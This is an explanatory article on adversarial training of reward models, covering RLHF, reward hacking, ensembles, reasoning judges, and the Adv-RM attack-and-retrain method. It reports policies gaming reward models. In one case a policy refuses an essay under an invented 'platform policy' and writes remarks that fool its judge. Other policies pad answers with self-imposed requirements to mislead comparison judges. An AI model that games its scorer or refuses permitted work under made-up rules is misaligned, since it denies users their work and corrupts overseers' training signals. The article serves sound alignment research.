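# Adversarial training of reward models: searching for bad answers that score well and retraining against them

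## Reward models and why training against them exposes their errors

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how much a person would like the answer. Developers of large language models use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, so a language model trained this way tends to drift towards bad answers that score well. One response is adversarial training of the reward model, in which developers search for such answers, usually by training a second language model to write them, and then retrain the reward model to score them low.

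### From human comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF begins with a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers first fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are answers written by people, to teach it to follow instructions. This produces the starting model, also called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the second stage developers collect comparisons.

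Each comparison produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected. In an example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The chosen answer, from another model, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and advises the user to check a recent source.

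To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. They then assume that the chance of a person choosing answer y_w over answer y_l depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

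$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative logarithm of this probability over the data set D of preference pairs:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

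A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the model ranks it correctly by 2 points and about 2.13 if the model ranks it wrongly by 2 points, so training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The loss includes only answers that occur in D, so the score for any other answer is an extrapolation.

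In the third stage the language model, now called the policy and written π, trains to raise the score. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy writes answers the starting model would hardly ever produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A common algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to exploit a reward model and requires no further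 training. It draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Why the policy finds the scorer's mistakes

In each step of policy training, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. The update uses only the score, so an answer that scores high because the reward model overrates bulleted lists is reinforced in the same way as one that scores equally high because it is good. The policy then samples more answers with lists, some of which score higher still, and training reinforces those in turn. This process works as a search for scoring errors even if no one designs an attack. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the relation between policy and reward model "semi-adversarial" and adds a second cause of trouble: the preference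 data stay fixed while the policy's answers change. As training goes on, the reward model scores more and more out-of-distribution answers, which are unlike those it was trained on.

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. It is also called reward gaming or overoptimization, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for the regime in which a further rise in the score strictly lowers true reward. A formal result suggests that reward hacking is hard to rule out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all possible stochastic policies, two reward functions that rank behaviour differently can meet this condition only if one of them is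 constant, and a constant reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. The theorem concerns what some policy could do, not how soon ordinary training would get there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had argued that a better reward model would solve reward gaming in principle, but left open whether it could do so in practice, which it called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

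### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

Measuring reward hacking directly requires a great many human judgments, because the differences are small and the policy's answers must be judged at many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a simulation that many later studies copied. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. They used it instead of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as chosen. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n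 sampling, and recorded how the proxy and gold scores changed.

At first the two rise together. The proxy score then keeps climbing while the gold score levels off, peaks and declines. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

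The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α is the initial return on optimisation and β is the rate at which that return falls. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

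Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably raise the gold score at that distance. In effect it stopped training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

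Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to out-of-distribution answers. They give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may have learned that longer is better without limit, and a policy can follow that rule well past the point where it holds. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Independent random noise in the proxy score would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus such noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking answers with high proxy scores then partly picks lucky noise, so only half of any gain in the proxy is real, but the gold score still rises indefinitely.

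The simulation measures how much the proxy differs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### Ensembles as the early defence

If each reward model has its own errors, an answer that scores too high on one may not do so on the others. The standard early defence was therefore to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores using the mean or the median. More cautious options are the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement.

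Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested the idea while controlling where the diversity came from. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing summaries faithful to a news article. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. This similarity hid how much the models disagreed about answers selected for a high score. When used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks.

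Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. The evaluator was a separate, larger reward model. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task with the largest reward models, it scored the selected summary above the starting model's in 85.3% of cases for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Under reinforcement learning, which changes the policy much more, the evaluator's score often fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened least with separately pretrained ensembles. A prompted language model that had never seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the evaluator, which was trained on them, so the evaluator's scores probably make ensembles look better than they are.

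The ensemble failed to prevent some hacks because every member rewarded them. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. The policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which helps avoid factual errors but is a poor way to summarise the news. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline cases near their training data but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it, where policy training leads.

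The other difficulty is that ensembles need a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, lists later variants that need less: several scoring heads on one shared network, small add-on weights for each member (LoRA), or one model made by averaging the weights of several. The LoRA and weight-averaging methods that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss all start from the same pretrained model, so they lose the diversity that had helped most.

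### Judges that reason before they score

Reward models have improved since 2023, and one that reasons before grading might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using Gao's design with newer models. Their gold scorer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The scorers used in training were LLM judges, which are large language models asked to evaluate answers. They were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to reproduce the gold scorer's grades. Some gave a grade immediately, while others first wrote out a chain of reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold scorer's reasoning.

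Every policy trained against a judge that graded without reasoning first ended in severe reward hacking, with near-perfect grades from the training judge and falling grades from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the hacking, but a KL penalty, tried at four strengths with the largest of these judges, did not prevent it. Agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers was again a poor predictor of how training would turn out. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on the agreement measure, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet the smaller judge produced policies whose gold grades kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast.

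The answers are worse than this apparent success suggests. A policy built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. It refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibited writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, followed by a comment that the response had correctly refused and offered alternatives, and an invented policy banning essays, personal development plans and answers about habits. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. The researchers read 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's instructions already said to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and several stricter versions also failed.

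The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the section of hard technical prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two sections. It wrote extra requirements into its answers and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's requirements and penalize the competing answer for not meeting them. Both misled judges are models from 2025, and the strongest result with the single-answer judge appeared only with Llama, so these results are weak evidence of how easily the same text would mislead a current judge.

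This finding is a problem for the gold-model method. In the 2022 experiments, the hack was detectable because the gold score fell. In these runs the gold score rose along with the training score, and only people reading the output noticed anything wrong. Gao and colleagues had expected their results to hold for policies too weak to manipulate the scorer actively, and had warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. An 8-billion-parameter policy that addresses remarks to its judge comes close to active manipulation, although trial and error under reward is enough to explain how it learned to do so. Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend adversarial training of the judge as one of several remedies for future work.

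### The 2016 proposal

The idea of an adversarial reward function predates RLHF for language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed reinforcement learning agents in general, using an imaginary cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. They observed that the learning system is a potentially powerful agent, while its reward function is a static object that cannot respond to being gamed. Under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", they proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that explores to find situations to which the learning system assigns a high reward but a human assigns a low one. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it. They added that the checking agent must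 be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

The same list of ideas includes combining several reward functions by taking their average or minimum, with the caution that some bad behaviour may affect all of them. Google's experiments with ensembles showed this happening seven years later.

The proposal took up one paragraph and came without an implementation. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a working version for language models and gives a reason the original would have been hard to carry out: it relies on human annotators to establish where the reward model is wrong, which is expensive and difficult. Good answers also score high, so someone has to read each high-scoring candidate to determine whether its score is a mistake. The search produces thousands of candidates, and it has to start again after every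 retraining because the new reward model has different weaknesses. Even to measure the problem, Gao's group had used a simulated human. Bukharin's group kept the adversarial search but replaced the annotator with the disagreement between two reward models.

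## How Adv-RM trains a policy to find high-scoring bad answers

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy. This policy is a language model that learns to write bad answers with high scores. An answer earns a high reward if the target reward model, the one under attack, scores it well while a second reward model scores it very badly. Nobody reads the answers during the search, so the method depends on how reliably a low score from the second model indicates a bad answer.

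### The search objective

R₁(x, y) is the target's score for answer y to prompt x, and R₂(x, y) is the second model's score. Each reward model has its own scale, so subtracting one raw score from the other would be meaningless. Bukharin and colleagues therefore normalise each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A normalised score of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above that model's average.

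Normalising over the whole data set still doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this in their ensembles by changing the training loss so that the two scores in each preference pair sum to roughly zero. Adv-RM instead compares the target's score with a threshold, T(x), which is the average score the target gives to the starting model's answers to prompt x. An answer counts as high-scoring if it beats this average, which is a fairly easy standard to meet.

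The simplest objective would be to maximise the disagreement between the two reward models, measured as the standard deviation of their scores, among answers that clear the threshold. With two models this is proportional to |R₁ − R₂|. The trouble is that both models may rate an answer highly and differ only about how highly. Scores of 4 and 1 show as much disagreement as scores of 1 and −2, but the first answer is probably good. Bukharin and colleagues therefore give the second model's score a negative weight λ, usually greater than 1:

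$$\max_{\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

They tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ. At λ = 10, lowering R₂ by one point adds as much to the adversarial policy's reward as raising R₁ by ten. Training therefore rewards the policy mainly for writing answers that the second model scores very low, and only a little for pushing the target's score far above the threshold.

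Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so the researchers turn the constraint into a reward with two cases:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant C is meant to make an answer below the threshold always earn less than one above it. The paper's list of settings gives C = −25, but subtracting −25 adds 25 points, which would strongly reward answers for falling below the threshold. The intended reward below the threshold is presumably R₁ − 25.

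Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn, with λ = 10 and T(x) = 0.2. The table gives invented scores for four answers, using the presumed penalty of 25.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Reward in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound explanation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 12 = −10.5 |
| A vague but acceptable explanation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 |
| An explanation with gibberish in the middle | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
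| One meaningless word | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 − 25 = −25.5 |

The explanation with gibberish wins by a wide margin, although the target scores the sound explanation higher. The meaningless word comes last because both reward models score it low, so it reveals no mistake in the target. Without the threshold, it would earn −0.5 + 30 = 29.5 and come first. It would also come first, with 24.5, if C were really −25.

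Even a penalty of 25 doesn't fully separate the two cases. An outstanding answer that scores 3 from both models would get 3 − 30 = −27, which is less than the meaningless word gets. This hardly matters, because neither answer is useful to the search.

### From rewards to a set of attacks

The adversarial policy starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and trains on the prompts used for RLHF with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other three. It makes an answer more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

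If the four answers in the table came from one such group, the explanation with gibberish would score 33.6 points above the average of the other three, so its probability would rise sharply. The vague explanation would score 3.3 points above the average of the others and become slightly more likely. The sound explanation would score 8.4 points below and the meaningless word 28.4 points below, so both would become less likely. Training therefore moves the policy away from good answers as well as from answers the target already scores low. In a simulated run, the target's scores rose during training while the second model's scores fell. One search takes about 12 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors.

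Bukharin and colleagues collect the answers that the policy writes throughout training and keep those that meet two conditions. The target's score must exceed T(x), and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ must have a z-score above 1.96, meaning that it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the starting model's answers. If the starting model's values followed a normal distribution, about 2.5% of them would exceed this limit.

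Suppose the weighted difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 9 among the starting model's answers. The explanation with gibberish then has a z-score of 21/9 = 2.33 and passes, while the vague explanation, at −0.19, does not.

### Why a low score from the second model suggests a bad answer

Two reward models trained on similar preferences should agree about answers like those in their training data, so strong disagreement suggests an out-of-distribution answer. Bukharin and colleagues add that such answers are likely to be poor because they depart from the expert answers in the data. This is only a presumption, since an unusual answer can also be excellent.

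They tested it in a simulation modelled on the one by Gao's group. The gold reward model was NVIDIA's public Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They used it to relabel an existing set of preference pairs, HelpSteer2-Preference, and trained two smaller reward models on the new labels. The two started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data. They then measured how disagreement between the two smaller models related to the gold score.

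The correlation was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers from the starting model but −0.70 among answers from the adversarial policy, where greater disagreement usually went with lower quality. The target's scores were similar in both sets, so they don't explain the difference. The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂. The −0.05 makes more sense for plain disagreement, because the weighted difference mostly follows the second model's score, which should be somewhat related to quality even among ordinary answers.

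The near-zero correlation counts against the ensemble defence that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean score, because for ordinary answers that formula penalises something almost unrelated to quality. Gleave and Irving reported a similar weakness in 2022. Their ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and choosing new training examples by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). Gleave and Irving suspected the cause was the pretrained model that all members of their ensemble shared.

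The correlation of −0.70 supports the method, but the conditions were favourable. Both reward models were trained on the gold model's labels, so a low score from the second model was bound to carry some information about the gold score. Correlations also tend to be stronger when one of the variables varies widely, and the search produces unusually large disagreements between the two models.

Giving so much weight to the second model also risks giving a high reward to good answers that this model wrongly scores as terrible. In the simulated attacks described below, this seems to have happened rarely, probably because writing very bad text is much easier than finding good text that a particular reward model underrates.

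### When both models make the same mistake

Adv-RM can't find a bad answer that both reward models overrate. To see why, split each score into the answer's true quality q, an error c that both models share, and an error of each model's own, u₁ or u₂. Then

$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2$$

and plain disagreement depends only on the separate errors:

$$R_1 - R_2 = u_1 - u_2$$

The weighted difference used in the search does contain the shared error, but only in a sum with true quality:

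$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

At λ = 10, one point of shared overrating lowers the reward by nine points, just as one point of real quality would. Suppose both models overrate bulleted lists. A poor answer with a true quality of −2 might gain 3.5 points for its list and receive 1.5 from each model. Its reward in the search is 1.5 − 15 = −13.5, lower than that of the sound explanation in the example above. RLOO would make such answers rarer, so the search moves away from mistakes the two models share.

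Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's scores alone can detect a shared error of this kind. If the quality of certain answers were higher and the shared error lower by the same amount, every score would be unchanged. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a problem with a checkable solution, or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

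In practice, it matters how much error two reward models share. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they had to measure quality with another learned model, and noise in that model can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole panel.

Shared pretraining makes the problem worse. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of several answers, other reward models with the same pretraining rated the chosen answers more favourably than models with separate pretraining did. The two reward models in Adv-RM's simulation shared both pretraining and preference data, so they are about the least diverse pair possible.

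Policies do find such shared errors when trained against an ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with an ensemble of models evaluating its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly, and call for better ways to detect out-of-distribution answers.

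### Simulated attacks

Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces a pair of answers that the target and the gold model rank in opposite order. Two similar answers can meet this condition by chance, so they add a stricter criterion for the simulation. The attack's target score must be above the starting model's average for that prompt, and its gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The paper describes this gold-score cutoff as the bottom 5% of the starting model's answers, though under a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

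They compared Adv-RM with four other ways of producing attacks:

- Ordinary overoptimisation trains a policy on the target's score for 150 steps, three times as long as gives the best result.
- TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. Its designers made it for attacking text classifiers.
- StyleAdv rewrites an answer in another style, such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose.
- RRM, a method for augmenting a reward model's training data, takes an answer written for a different prompt.

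On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, even under the strict criterion. On training prompts, it succeeded 99.3% of the time under the ordinary criterion and 92.9% under the strict one. The overoptimisation method succeeded on 7.6% of test prompts, or 1.3% under the strict criterion. TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% but never met the strict criterion, and the other two methods never succeeded. Adv-RM made only four attempts per prompt, whereas TextFooler and StyleAdv made at least 50. However, Adv-RM had the advantage of a second reward model to help it choose, and it kept the attempt with the largest weighted difference.

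Overoptimisation did poorly, often producing good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A policy trained only to raise the score learns to write worse answers only when that helps the score. Adv-RM rewards low quality directly, as far as the second model can measure it. Its attacks are therefore much worse answers than ordinary RLHF would produce after the same amount of training, and they may exploit different mistakes in the reward model.

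In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the method to measure what each contributes. The figures are again strict success rates in the simulation, where the full method scores 92.9%.

| Part removed | Strict success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Filtering | 73.3% |
| Unequal weights for the two reward models | 16.4% |
| Reward threshold | 0.0% |

The formulas explain the two large drops. With equal weights, the reward is R₁ − R₂, so a very good answer with scores of 4 and 1 gets the same reward of 3 as a bad one with scores of 1 and −2. At λ = 10, the good answer gets −6 and the bad one gets 21. Without the threshold, the policy can get the highest reward by writing text that both reward models score very low, like the meaningless word in the example. None of this text counts as a success, because the target model correctly gives it a low score.

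### Attacks on public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. These were Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and Llama-Nemotron 70B, the gold model from the simulation. The researchers used Llama-Nemotron as the second reward model when attacking the other two, and one of NVIDIA's in-house reward models when attacking Llama-Nemotron itself.

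This experiment has no gold model, so people and LLM judges decided which answer in each pair was worse. Four annotators assessed about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each answer, and they could call two answers similar in quality. The LLM judges were DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and Meta's Llama 405B, with 128 prompts each. Each LLM judge compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

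| Target and method | Annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork 27B, overoptimisation | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, overoptimisation | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B, TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |
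| Nemotron 340B, overoptimisation | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Adv-RM did better than both alternatives in every comparison. The annotators put its success rate against Nemotron 340B at 79%, and DeepSeek-R1 put its rates against both Nemotron models lower still. The paper's introduction therefore slightly overstates the results when it claims success rates of over 80% for all three reward models.

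The search found a different flaw in each target. Skywork 27B gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B did so for long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B for answers without punctuation. No one had specified these flaws in advance, though a human reader could spot any of them.

Reward models can still be sensitive to small changes of wording, despite TextFooler's weak results. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that applies predefined transformations to a reward model's inputs, includes a case in which version 0.2 of the Skywork model reverses its preference after a change of only a few words. This reversal shows that the scorer is inconsistent, but an attack in the sense used here also requires the altered answer to be worse, and replacing a word with a synonym often leaves the quality much the same.

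Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer involving Skywork 27B and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the search against Nemotron 340B looked for answers that Llama-Nemotron 70B scored very low, and such answers were unlikely to mislead Llama-Nemotron. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron used an in-house model as the second scorer instead, so their failure to transfer to Nemotron 340B is better evidence that the two models have different weaknesses.

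All three target reward models date from 2024, but search by reinforcement learning still works on newer ones. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense that the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored above GPT-5's answers in at least 97.6% of cases. Random strings of tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers.

### What the gap between judges implies

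The attack success rate on Llama-Nemotron 70B is 83% according to the annotators, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. The reported standard errors give 95% intervals of about 73 to 93%, 63 to 79% and 17 to 31%, respectively, so chance could explain much of the difference between the first two rates, but not the low rate from Llama 405B.

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may mislead LLM judges too, in which case the judges underestimate the success rate. The judge Llama 405B and the target Llama-Nemotron 70B both come from Meta's Llama models, which fits this suggestion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models make more of the same errors when they share a developer or base architecture. Errors are also more correlated between more accurate models, so better judges won't necessarily be more independent.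 Llama 405B's verdicts on the other two targets, at 99% and 82%, were close to the annotators'. But the attacks on each target also differed, and a patch of gibberish in a long text is easier to miss than an answer that only repeats the prompt.

Judging each pair in both orders could also have lowered the figure. An attack counted as a failure if the judge's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, even though the judge had not consistently preferred the bad answer. The TextFooler results suggest that this may matter. Llama 405B rated the altered answer worse in only 1 or 2% of cases, compared with 13 to 20% for the annotators. The two answers in these pairs are nearly identical, so the judge probably gave no consistent preference for most of them. The published success rates don't separate inconsistent verdicts from mistaken ones, so they don't show how much each contributed to the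 24%.

On the TextFooler pairs, DeepSeek-R1 overstated the attack's success compared with the annotators. For Skywork 27B, it rated the altered answer worse in 56% of cases, while the annotators did so in 20%. A researcher who had used only Llama 405B, by contrast, would have wrongly concluded that Llama-Nemotron 70B resists most of Adv-RM's attacks. LLM judges can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success, and the size of the error depends on the kind of attack.

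Using more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges and estimated that the ten provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. This agrees with a standard formula for J judges with an average error correlation of ρ:

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

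Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The annotators' 50 or so pairs per method could do this for the attack results, though a sample that small has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points for the two Nemotron models.

In roughly one in six attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, and one in five on Nemotron 340B, the annotators did not find the adversarial answer worse than the other one. Some of these pairs were probably ties. When Adv-RM builds its training data, it marks every answer that passes the filter as rejected, without a human check. If the proportion is similar there, a substantial minority of the adversarial pairs train the reward model on a preference that people don't have.

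## What retraining on Adv-RM's examples changed

Bukharin and colleagues retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the answers their search found, then ran RLHF with the retrained models. The resulting policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

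### Turning found answers into preference pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss needs two answers to each prompt, and the search supplies only one. Bukharin and colleagues take the other from the starting model and label it as chosen, with the found answer as rejected. They pick an answer that the target scores above the average for the starting model's answers to that prompt, to avoid training the target to prefer a poor answer. The target must also score the found answer higher than the chosen one, so if the label is right, every adversarial pair corrects a mistake that the target makes.

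In the invented example about autumn leaves, the average score was 0.2, and the explanation with gibberish in the middle scored 1.0. It can't be paired with the sound explanation, because the target scores that one 1.5 and so already ranks the two correctly. The vague but acceptable explanation, which scored 0.3, qualifies. Training on this pair teaches the reward model that a vague explanation is better than one with gibberish.

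Adv-RM uses the target's own scores to select which of the starting model's answers are good enough to be chosen, so errors in those scores can enter the new data here too. If the target overrates bulleted lists, the chosen answers will contain more lists than usual, and retraining may make it overrate lists even more while correcting its high scores for gibberish.

### How hard a wrongly ranked pair pulls

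Let Δ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The loss for the pair is −log σ(Δ), and its gradient shows how strongly the pair pulls on the reward model's weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

The factor σ(−Δ) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is small when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 when the model ranks it incorrectly by a wide margin.

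| Chosen answer's lead, Δ | Probability of the labelled order | Loss | Strength of pull, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1.5 points therefore has more than eight times the loss of a pair it ranks correctly by 1.5 points, and it pulls about four and a half times as hard, so a small number of adversarial pairs can matter. HelpSteer2, the dataset used in these experiments, has about ten thousand answer pairs, so a thousand adversarial pairs would make up 9% of the enlarged set. If the model ranked all the ordinary pairs correctly by 1.5 points and all the adversarial ones wrongly by the same margin, the adversarial pairs would supply 31% of the total pull. The real share is probably smaller, because reward models also rank many ordinary pairs wrongly or by a narrow margin.

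These figures describe the old reward model, but Bukharin and colleagues train a new one from scratch. At first the new model has no firm preference within any pair, so all pairs pull with a strength of about 0.5. The adversarial pairs pull harder only if the new model starts to learn the old mistake from the ordinary pairs. Suppose the preferred answers in the ordinary pairs tend to be longer. The model then starts to give higher scores to long texts with gibberish, and so begins to rank the adversarial pairs wrongly. The pull of those pairs grows until the model learns to score gibberish lower.

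### Labels that nobody checks

Bukharin and colleagues did not collect human labels for the new pairs, reasoning that the attack nearly always succeeds. This held in the simulation, as judged by the gold model, but annotators confirmed only about four in five of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. They did not report a human check of the attacks on the 8-billion-parameter models the team retrained on real preference data.

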